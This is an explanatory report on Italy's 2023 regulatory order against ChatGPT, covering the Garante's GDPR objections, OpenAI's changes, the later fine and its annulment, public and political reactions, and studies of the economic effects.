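# Marco Montemagno on Italy's 2023 ban of ChatGPT

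## What did the Garante order, and why did ChatGPT go offline and return?

Marco Montemagno is an Italian digital entrepreneur and broadcaster who explains technology to a general audience. Italy's 2023 ban of ChatGPT, which cut that public off from the chatbot for four weeks, consisted of two separate acts. On 30 March 2023, the Italian data protection authority (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali) ordered OpenAI, the American company that runs ChatGPT, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI then disabled access from the country from 31 March to 28 April. The authority, which Italians call the Garante privacy or just the Garante, is an independent body and was applying the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

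### The data breach and the urgent order

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview and added a paid version, ChatGPT Plus, on 1 February 2023. On 20 March a software bug sent some users' traffic to other users, and for about nine hours people could see the titles of strangers' chats. Some subscribers' names, email addresses, card expiry dates and last four card digits were also visible. *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the Garante privacy's decision that ended the inquiry, gives the fullest account. The bug was not caused by an outside attack. It affected 1.2% of the Plus subscribers active in those hours, and OpenAI counted 440 people in Italy among those potentially exposed.

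The Garante later rated the incident as one of low severity. But press reports about it prompted the authority to open an inquiry on its own initiative, and the inquiry went well beyond the bug. The authority's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed the order of 30 March alone, under an internal rule for urgent cases. Such an order needs the board's confirmation, and the four-member board confirmed it nine days later, on 8 April, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

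Stanzione's order raised four objections to ChatGPT itself, one of which was the lack of notice. Under the GDPR, a company that collects personal data must explain to the people concerned, in clear and accessible terms, what it does with the data and why. OpenAI had a privacy policy, but only in English, and new users could not read it before entering their details. The policy also covered only users, although OpenAI had trained its models largely on text from the public internet, which contains information about many people who have never used ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that it had published more than 170 posts, papers and notices about its work since 2016. The Garante answered that ordinary people had no reason to look for research papers, which seems hard to dispute.

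The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data. The GDPR permits the use of personal data on six grounds: consent, a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or the "legitimate interest" of the company or others. A company must choose one before it starts and be able to prove that it did. OpenAI argued that the GDPR began to apply only once people in the EU had discovered ChatGPT and started using it as a service, and said it had finished a first draft of its legitimate-interest assessment on 24 February 2023. The Garante held that the GDPR's application depends on the company's decision to offer the service, not on the public's discovery of it. On that reading, the draft was almost three months late.

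Another issue was accuracy. Personal data must be correct, and a company must take reasonable steps to fix or delete what is wrong. ChatGPT builds its answers by predicting likely words, and some of what it produces about real people is false. OpenAI pointed to the warnings it had shown users since launch. In 2024, a task force of European data protection authorities concluded that such warnings are useful but do not exempt the company from the accuracy requirement.

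The Garante's last objection was that OpenAI did not check users' ages at sign-up, though its terms set a minimum age of 13 and required a parent's permission up to 18. The Garante feared that minors would receive answers unsuited to their development. OpenAI argued that neither Italian law nor the GDPR requires age verification. In 2024 the Garante replied more narrowly that OpenAI relied on a contract with each user as its ground for running the service, and that without an age check it could not show its contracts with teenagers were valid.

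### A limit on data, and a block by OpenAI

Stanzione used a provisional limitation of processing, which requires a company to stop handling certain personal data during an inquiry. The order applied to OpenAI and covered the data of people in Italy. The Italian jurist Vitalba Azzollini has argued that the Garante did not itself block the service. That is correct as a description of the legal act, and OpenAI itself switched ChatGPT off for Italian users.

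In practice, OpenAI could hardly have served people in Italy without processing their data, because ChatGPT needs an account and handles whatever the user types. The Garante also treated access as dependent on its own decision. It announced in a press release of 12 April, Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), that it would suspend the limitation only after OpenAI had met its conditions, and that ChatGPT could then become accessible from Italy again. In effect, the Garante made it unlawful to run the service in Italy as it stood, and OpenAI chose to withdraw it.

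Disabling access stopped OpenAI from collecting new conversations from Italy, but it did not affect Italians' data in the text the models had already been trained on. The complaints about non-users and false output concerned that data.

### Nine conditions and what OpenAI changed

OpenAI wrote to the Garante on 3 April to offer a meeting, and its managers spoke with the board by video on 5 April. In letters of 6 and 7 April the company offered to cooperate and asked the authority to revoke the limitation. On 11 April the board instead set nine conditions and agreed to suspend the limitation once OpenAI had met the first seven, while the inquiry continued.

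| Condition | Deadline | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a notice on training, for users and non-users | 30 April | Published a privacy policy and help pages covering training |
| Let people in Italy, users or not, object to training on data obtained from third parties | 30 April | Added a form for objections and deletion requests, plus an email address |
| Let people correct false output about themselves, or have the data erased if correction is impossible | 30 April | Continued research on correction; took requests by email or the same form |
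| Show the notice before sign-up, and to existing users on their return | 30 April | Put links on the home, log-in and sign-up pages, and a pop-up for existing users |
| Drop contract as the legal basis for training on users' data; choose consent or legitimate interest | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
| Let users opt out of training, if the basis is legitimate interest | 30 April | Offered an opt-out form |
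| Add an age gate that excludes minors by declared age | 30 April | Refused under-13s; admitted those aged 13 to 17 who declared a parent's consent |
| Submit a plan for age verification | 31 May, in operation by 30 September | Sent a list of options on 31 May; named a provider on 29 September |
| Run an information campaign agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Ran newspaper notices and an interview without prior agreement |

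OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had complied with the first seven points, and ChatGPT came back the same day. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*, a notice from a privacy professionals' association, highlights the more visible privacy policy and a new form that let EU citizens refuse to have their data used for training.

OpenAI met the concern about notice most fully. It also did what the Garante asked on the legal basis, but the Garante had asked for little. The regulator ruled out contract, let the company choose between the other two grounds, and reserved the power to examine that choice later. This left open whether legitimate interest can justify training on the data of millions of people who never used the product. The accuracy problem was even more clearly deferred, since OpenAI had no reliable way to correct a model and offered instead to keep a person's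 information out of the answers when correction failed.

OpenAI's age gate was looser than the one the Garante had ordered. The Garante wanted new users to declare that they were over 18, but OpenAI asked for a date of birth and let teenagers through if they confirmed that a parent had agreed. Neither version could stop a child who lied about their age, because both relied on what users declared. The Garante did not hold the difference against OpenAI, and in 2024 it counted the gate as a mitigating factor.

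Actual age verification came later. OpenAI's 31 May list of possible methods included Italy's public digital identity system, credit cards, AI-based estimates and third-party checks. The Garante declined to pick one because it considered the choice the company's responsibility. OpenAI hired Yoti, a firm specialising in age checks. After a short trial, users in Italy could prove their age with a selfie, an identity document or a credit card, and Yoti passed only a session number and the result to OpenAI. In September OpenAI reported an error of 1.79 years for the selfie method, which is large for a cutoff age of 13.

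The Garante objected to how OpenAI handled the information campaign. On 15 May OpenAI cited an interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, in *La Repubblica*, notices in that paper and *La Stampa*, and a page on its website. It also proposed making an educational video with the authority. Three days later the Garante expressed "strong opposition" because OpenAI had agreed none of this with it beforehand. OpenAI then offered radio and television messages. In June the Garante judged the newspaper and television plans below expectations and refused to let OpenAI use its logo. OpenAI later called the affair a misunderstanding and said it had no marketing department at the time.

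How much of the change was due to the ban is debatable. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), an essay on what became of the case, credits the ban with a privacy notice, a training opt-out and an age verification system "within weeks", and holds that OpenAI would not have set up a European presence voluntarily. Some of this gives the regulator too much credit. The April measure was an age gate, and age verification took until the autumn. By OpenAI's account, users could already opt out of training through an online form in February 2023, and the company founded its Irish subsidiary on 24 March, six days before the order. The evidence that the regulator made a difference is much stronger for non-users, since OpenAI confirmed to the Garante in 2024 that they had no way to object to training until the authority intervened.

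### The fine of 2024 and the court case

The inquiry continued for another year and a half. The Garante sent OpenAI formal charges on 26 January 2024 and adopted its final decision on 2 November. It fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.58% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2023, and ordered a new six-month information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet. *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) dates the fine to 20 December, the day of the press release.

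The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, of which €9 million was for the missing legal basis, the poor notice and the absence of age checks. Another €320,000 was for the breach that started the case, and only because OpenAI had notified the Irish authority and not the Italian one. The remaining €5.68 million, more than a third of the total, was for the botched campaign of May 2023. The Garante made no finding on accuracy, which it classed as a continuing problem. It sent that file to Ireland, along with the question of whether legitimate interest could justify the training.

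Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company with a base in the EU answers to a single lead authority, in the country of that base, for processing that affects people in several member states. OpenAI had no recognised base in the EU until 15 February 2024, so each national authority could act on its own territory. From that date, the Irish authority took the lead. The Garante considered that it still had jurisdiction over infringements already completed by then, and that only continuing ones passed to the Irish authority.

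OpenAI challenged the decision in Rome. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine, on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 Judge Damiana Colla of the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision. She accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened the case in January 2024, but held that it should have handed over the file three weeks later, when OpenAI's Irish base gained recognition.

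Much of the dispute concerned a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together. The opinion provides that pending proceedings move to the new lead authority, and describes the questions it addresses as "mainly" about continuing infringements. The Garante took this to mean that the rule was limited to such infringements. Colla replied that "mainly" does not mean "only", and that an authority's final decision fixes its competence, which the Garante had not yet taken in February 2024. She also objected that if competence depended on the type of infringement, a court would have to examine the merits of a case before it knew whether the authority had any right to decide it.

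She decided the case on competence and did not rule on OpenAI's other grounds, so the judgment leaves open whether the company broke the GDPR. The full reasons became available on 28 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). A week later, in *Establish, Then Escape?*, the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga found the reasoning on competence unpersuasive and saw a possible question for the EU's Court of Justice. As their title suggests, a company under investigation can open an office in another member state and so take a case about its past conduct away from the authority that built it. The Irish authority can still pursue the case against OpenAI, but when Colla ruled, no other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period, as the Cross-Border Data Forum observed the next day.

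At that point the Garante had not yet seen the court's reasons or decided whether to appeal. The annulment covers only the decision of November 2024. OpenAI did not ask the court to annul the orders of 30 March and 11 April 2023, which took ChatGPT offline and set the terms of its return.

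## What is on record of Montemagno's view of the ban?

No statement by Montemagno about the ban is known. Web searches in Italian and English found nothing from him on the Garante's order, the four weeks without ChatGPT or its return. He may have commented at the time, because the searches did not cover LinkedIn or Facebook and found none of his videos or posts from that spring. The Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano named eight of the signatories of a petition to restore ChatGPT. Montemagno is not among those eight, but he could still have signed.

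Montemagno co-founded and ran Blogosfere, one of Italy's larger blog networks, which the company Populis later bought. He also presented *Reporter Diffuso*, a Saturday-morning programme about the internet, for seven years, according to *Marco Montemagno*, a profile by Celebrity Speakers, an agency that books his talks. The programme aired on Sky TG24, Sky's Italian news channel. In 2013 he founded StartupItalia, which runs an online platform for students and entrepreneurs. *Marco Montemagno*, a profile on the financial website Zonebourse, also lists him as the founder of Up, a Milan company that sells professional training and coaching. Filippo Satolli has been Up's chief executive since 2022.

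He earns part of his living by teaching and speaking about digital tools. A newer profile, Celebrity Speakers' *Marco Montemagno Keynote Speaker, Virtual Event Speaker*, lists a guide fee of more than £20,000 for talks in Italian or English. His subjects include AI, online marketing and startups, and his audience is mainly professionals, business leaders and entrepreneurs. He reaches them through videos, podcasts, newsletters, live events and Monty!, his platform on innovation and future skills. The agency also says he has an audience of "millions", but this is advertising copy and gives no figures.

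Someone in this line of work has a commercial interest in Italians being able to use ChatGPT. That does not show what Montemagno thought of the order, since he could have wanted access to the tool and still agreed with the Garante about privacy or children.

His views on AI in general are almost as poorly documented. On 24 October 2024 he gave a public talk on technology, business and AI at H-FARM, an Italian campus for education and startups, but the campus's announcement does not quote him. The closest thing to an opinion in his own words is the title of his podcast episode from 10 April 2026, *7 cose che ancora fai a mano nel 2026 (e non dovresti)*, or "7 things you still do by hand in 2026 (and shouldn't)". It suggests that he favours automating routine work, but does not show how he thinks AI should be regulated.

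Montemagno has some experience of technology policy. According to CSA's *Marco Montemagno*, another speakers' agency profile, he founded Reboot Italy, which promotes new media and technologies to politicians, and has advised companies and the Italian government on internet law. The agency describes his expertise as copyright and file sharing, but does not report what advice he gave.

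## How did Italians react, and did the ban harm Italy's standing in technology?

Many Italians took a public position on the order within days. Matteo Salvini, a deputy prime minister and leader of the League party, attacked it, as did a group of entrepreneurs and academics. Other academics defended it. Many users looked for ways to bypass the block.

### Was the order excessive?

Salvini called the Garante's decision disproportionate. On Instagram he added that it was "hypocritical" to block ChatGPT over privacy when many other online services with privacy problems stay open, according to Neowin's *Italian deputy Prime Minister calls ChatGPT block excessive*. He complained that Italians now had to consider using a VPN, a service that routes a connection through another country, "as happens in China and in countries without freedom".

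On 4 April he told the Foreign Press Association in Rome that young people, companies and startups used ChatGPT for work, and that Italy would fall behind the rest of Europe without it. He said that if only one of the 27 EU countries had acted, either the other 26 were not paying attention or there had been "too much zeal". Al-Sibai reported the remarks in *Italy’s Deputy Prime Minister Furious His Regulators Banned ChatGPT*.

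Others besides Salvini mentioned authoritarian governments. On 1 April the computer scientist Enrico Nardelli, writing on the Nexa mailing list (2023), an Italian forum on internet policy, called such comparisons out of place, because the Garante's board did not owe its seats to the government then in office. Salvini's complaint supports Nardelli's point, because a government that controlled the regulator would not have needed to criticise it on Instagram.

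Nardelli found no formal fault with the order and would have gone further. He expected OpenAI to fix the privacy notice and the age check in well under six months. False output would be much harder to fix, so he wondered whether the law on public information could justify a longer block. He noted that he was not a lawyer.

A contributor to Univrmagazine, the University of Verona's magazine, took a different view of the other 26 countries' inaction. The contributor counted breaches of five articles of the GDPR, which is the same law in every member state. The contributor thought the Garante had simply applied that law, and was puzzled that nobody else had. The contributor also wrongly thought Italy was ahead of its neighbours in letting an independent authority suspend a service. The GDPR gives every national authority the power to limit processing, but the Garante was unusual in using that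 power against ChatGPT before finishing its inquiry.

Salvini objected to the remedy, so a list of breaches does not fully answer him. A regulator that suspects a breach can set a deadline for fixing it and leave the service running, and the Garante itself switched to setting conditions with deadlines within two weeks. A better defence of the urgent order is that it got a quick response from OpenAI, which offered a meeting four days later.

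### The petition and the fear of hostility to innovation

The entrepreneurs and academics petitioned on Change.org for ChatGPT's return and for updated rules on AI. The signatories that Blitz Quotidiano named include Luciano Pietronero of the Enrico Fermi research centre, Paolo Traverso of the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, Paolo Merialdo of Roma Tre university and Paolo Cellini of Luiss university. Marco Trombetti of the translation company Translated also signed, as did three startup investors: Gianluca Dettori of Primo Ventures, Luigi Capello of LVenture and Paola Bonomo of Italian Angels for Growth. There were about ten other petitions on the same site for the service's return.

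The signatories wrote that the block had seriously damaged citizens, professionals and companies, and they compared ChatGPT's arrival to that of the internet. They wanted the authorities to revise the GDPR, which they described as ten years old (it was about seven, as the EU adopted it in 2016), so that it would balance "real, and not only formal" privacy against other rights. They warned that if the block continued, Italy and all of Europe would become hostile to innovation.

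That warning was about a long block, but this one ended after four weeks. Their separate complaint about the GDPR remained after ChatGPT came back, because OpenAI had changed its service but the law had stayed the same.

Ruben Razzante, who teaches information law, defended the order as "courageous and opportune" in *Intelligenza artificiale, dal Garante un altolà opportuno* (2023). He feared that unchecked use of personal data would turn the digital world into a Wild West. He also noted that the Garante had looked into other AI systems besides ChatGPT, which partly answers the charge of hypocrisy.

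But Razzante shared part of the petitioners' worry. He wrote that an authoritarian ban on AI tools would deprive the algorithms of data and make them less useful, for example in preventive medicine. He supported the order because he saw it as an attempt to balance progress and rights. He also agreed that European law had gaps, and noted that the EU's AI regulation was late.

The lawyer Lucio Scudiero (2023) raised a more practical difficulty in *La sfida di ChatGPT per adempiere alle richieste del Garante*, an article in the newspaper *Il Foglio*. He wrote that a proper age check would paradoxically require more AI and complicate the handling of personal data. OpenAI's later selfie check did require more AI, as he had predicted, but Yoti ran it, which limited the data that reached OpenAI.

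Some politicians used the episode to start a debate on regulation. On 4 April, Democratic Party councillors in Lombardy presented two regional bills on AI, one of which ChatGPT had written. Their group leader, Pierfrancesco Majorino, called it a provocation, according to VareseNews' *Il Pd lombardo vuole una legge sull’intelligenza artificale* (2023). The AI-written bill proposed an observatory to regulate systems like ChatGPT, Blitz Quotidiano reported. Luca Mari, an academic at Università Carlo Cattaneo, helped the councillors draft the other bill.

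### VPNs and opinion on X

With a VPN, someone in Milan could appear to be connecting to ChatGPT from Paris. One participant on the Nexa mailing list described a friend with no technical background who declared "io non ci rinuncio!" ("I'm not giving it up!"), installed a VPN and was back on ChatGPT the same day.

Search data suggest that many other Italians at least considered using a VPN. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. On 3 April, the first working day after the ban began, Google searches about VPNs were 52 percentage points above that estimate. The gap averaged about 21 points over the week. These points are on Google's relative scale of search interest, so they don't measure the share of Italians looking for a VPN.

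Searches for VPNs also don't show that people used them. Better evidence of use comes from Tor, a free network that hides a user's location. Italian use of Tor "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder to block, rose by about 9%, while use of its ordinary entry points barely changed. VPN searches fell back over the week, which Kreitmeir and Raschky took as a sign that people had found a way to reach ChatGPT, though some may have just given up.

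In *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans*, Bolici, Varone and Diana (2024) used a language model to classify the tone of 15,005 Italian-language posts on Twitter (now X) from 24 March to 4 May 2023. Negative posts made up 34% in the week before the ban, 61% during it and 36% in the week after. The share of positive posts fell from 17% to 11%, then rose to 29%.

This is weak evidence of how many people opposed the order. A post attacking OpenAI's use of data would also count as negative, and the total includes reposts, so a few popular messages could strongly affect it. The researchers kept only posts that contained "ChatGPT" and at least one of ten other terms, such as "ban", "block" and "VPN".

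To learn people's reasons, Bolici and colleagues removed duplicate posts and read a random sample of 750. Most reported the news or discussed AI in general. Only 152 gave an argument about the order, 100 against it and 52 in favour.

| Argument | Posts | Position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI misuses personal data, or the ban pushes people to unsafe VPNs | 28 | For |
| The ban is authoritarian | 25 | Against |
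| Italy is holding back technology and falling behind | 22 | Against |
| Other companies already have our data, so the ban is pointless and unfair | 22 | Against |
| Companies must respect the law and people's rights | 19 | For |
| General distrust of public institutions | 16 | Against |
| The ban hurts businesses that use or build on ChatGPT | 12 | Against |
| A targeted ban is compatible with innovation | 5 | For |
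| ChatGPT already complied with the law | 3 | Against |

Critics of the order outnumbered supporters by about two to one, but the most common single argument, about privacy, favoured it. Salvini's main themes all appeared in the posts. Concern about harm to business, which was central to the petition, was fairly rare. We can't infer from these posts what Italians as a whole thought, because people who post about ChatGPT on X are not a representative sample.

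The same 750 posts included 17 that explained how to reach ChatGPT through a VPN and 14 from people who said they were using one. Another 11 advertised alternative chatbots. Fast-rising Google searches included "free vpn" and "pizzagpt", one such alternative. The privacy worry about VPNs is reasonable, since the operator of a free VPN can see which sites its users visit. Some people who used one to get around the privacy order may have known even less about its operator than about OpenAI.

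### Did other countries follow Italy?

News reports abroad, such as iTnews Asia's *Italian minister says country's ban on ChatGPT is excessive*, presented Italy as the first Western country to act against an AI chatbot. The experts in ITPro's *Italy's ChatGPT ban branded an "overreaction" by experts* said the ban hindered innovation and distracted from legitimate concerns about AI and privacy. Kreitmeir and Raschky, of Monash University in Australia, treated the ban as a case of internet censorship and discussed it alongside research on China's firewall. They dropped "censoring" from the title of the 2024 version of their paper.

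Other European regulators also investigated ChatGPT but did not ban it. France announced an investigation on 11 April, Spain on 13 April and Germany on 24 April (Bertomeu, Lin et al., *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, 2023). The press had initially reported that these countries were considering bans of their own. In September, Jeremy Bertomeu, an accounting researcher at Washington University in St Louis, still thought further bans in the EU unlikely, though he expected that talks among regulators could lead to restrictions (WashU Olin, *A cautionary tale*, 2023).

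Salvini was right that Italy alone forced the service offline, but wrong to suggest that other countries saw nothing worth investigating. Within three weeks of his speech, three of the largest had opened inquiries. The Verona contributor was partly right, since other regulators shared the Garante's legal concerns but left ChatGPT running while they investigated.

### What happened to programmers' work

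The most quoted figure for the ban's economic harm is a fall of around 50% in Italian developers' output. It comes from the first version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper, dated 20 April 2023, when ChatGPT was still offline in Italy. They studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared changes in Italy with those in Austria and France over the same days.

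The 50% is the fall in the chance that a developer would publish a software release, a finished version for others to download, on the first two working days of the ban, not a fall in overall output. The daily chance was only about 2.4% to begin with. The fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Broader measures of these users' activity showed no significant change, and releases recovered after two days.

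The two economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covers more than 36,000 users and adds Spain to the comparison. This time they compared the four working days from 3 to 6 April with the same weekdays a week earlier. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output. The main exception was that the chance of a user closing an "issue" (a logged bug or task), already low, fell by roughly a third.

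Less experienced users did slightly better without ChatGPT. Their chance of producing something on a given day rose by about two percentage points, from around 23%, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's code at the time contained errors that beginners struggled to spot, though they say ChatGPT may instead have distracted them.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied a longer period and reached a different result. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it, and matched Italians with similar users in the other two countries. Productivity, measured as the total of new projects, code updates and proposed changes, fell by 6.4% in Italy during the ban and then returned to its earlier level. Italian users also took up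 8.4% fewer new programming languages, but the statistical evidence for that is weaker.

The two teams disagree most about beginners. Bonabi and colleagues found that productivity among the newest quarter of users fell by 15.2%. They attribute the difference to the longer period they studied, but that can't fully explain it, because they also found a drop of about 8% across all users in the first week alone. The teams also used different comparison countries and definitions of a beginner (Kreitmeir and Raschky counted everyone who had joined since 2017). It is unclear which of these choices matters.

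The weekly figures make the 6.4% fall look less certain, because they show a significant fall only in the first and fourth weeks of the ban. The fourth week included an Italian holiday on Tuesday 25 April. The researchers adjusted for the number of working days, but that would not account for people who took the Monday off too.

Bonabi and colleagues also write that beginners did not fully recover in the four weeks after ChatGPT returned, but they report in the same passage that by then no experience group differed significantly from its pre-ban level. An incomplete recovery, if real, would be the best evidence of harm that outlasted the ban. Overall, Italians were 9.6% more active in reviewing code and discussing projects after the ban than before it.

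Both teams studied public projects, so neither measured the private code that companies write. Bonabi and colleagues assume that Italians had no other general-purpose chatbot to switch to, although people on X were advertising several. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available during the ban.

### Share prices and financial analysts

Bertomeu and colleagues used stock prices to look for economic harm from the ban. They matched 228 listed Italian companies with 228 similar ones elsewhere in the EU and in the UK, and focused on the industries whose work ChatGPT seemed most able to do, namely information and professional, scientific and technical services. During the ban, shares of Italian companies in those industries lost about 9% relative to those of their foreign counterparts, after allowing for how other Italian companies did. Smaller and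 younger companies also did worse than larger and older ones.

The Italian market as a whole showed no significant change. The researchers suggest that the ban may have protected some established companies from new competitors while hurting others, so that the effects cancelled out.

It is hard to know how much of the 9% the ban caused. Bertomeu and colleagues saw no notable recovery in the two months after ChatGPT returned, although the shares should have recovered if investors had marked them down because companies couldn't use it. They suggest that investors had lost confidence in Italian regulation, which would support the petitioners' fears. But an unrelated problem at a few large companies could also explain the lack of a recovery, since the calculation gives more weight to bigger firms.

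Bertomeu and colleagues base their results on investors' beliefs. They write that the results concern the potential long-term costs of restricting AI, not actual damage to the Italian economy. The full title of WashU Olin's article goes further than the paper and says that the ban "hurt businesses, economy".

The evidence on financial analysts is more convincing because it compares people who follow the same company. Bertomeu and colleagues studied 177 analysts, about a third of them based in Italy, who covered 112 Italian firms. During the ban, those in Italy were 10.9% less likely to issue a forecast than those abroad. The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), added text-detection tools and found signs that analysts in Italy had used less AI during the ban. Forecasts became less accurate, and the gap between buying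 and selling prices for shares widened. The abstract of that version does not mention the 9% fall in share prices.

### Could four weeks do lasting damage?

These studies probably understate what a complete block would have done, because some of the Italians in the data could still reach ChatGPT through VPNs. This matters more for independent programmers than for staff at large companies, many of which forbid VPNs on work devices. This difference may help explain why the effect is clearer among analysts than among people writing public code.

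The ban's short duration is a bigger obstacle to judging its effect on Italy's standing. Most people expected ChatGPT to return, so a company could put off a task for a few weeks and had little reason to move abroad. A country falls behind in technology when founders leave or investors stay away, which takes months or years. None of these researchers measured investment, new companies or emigration. Their results show that some Italians had come to rely on ChatGPT within four months of its release, but can't show whether anyone later avoided Italy because of the order.

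The clearest sign that privacy regulation may have made AI companies more cautious was a delay across the whole EU. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the general public on 10 May 2023 but did not launch it in the EU until 13 July. The dates do not show that the Italian order caused this delay. The delay also did not create the gap between Italy and its neighbours that Salvini had predicted, since people in France and Germany waited just as long.
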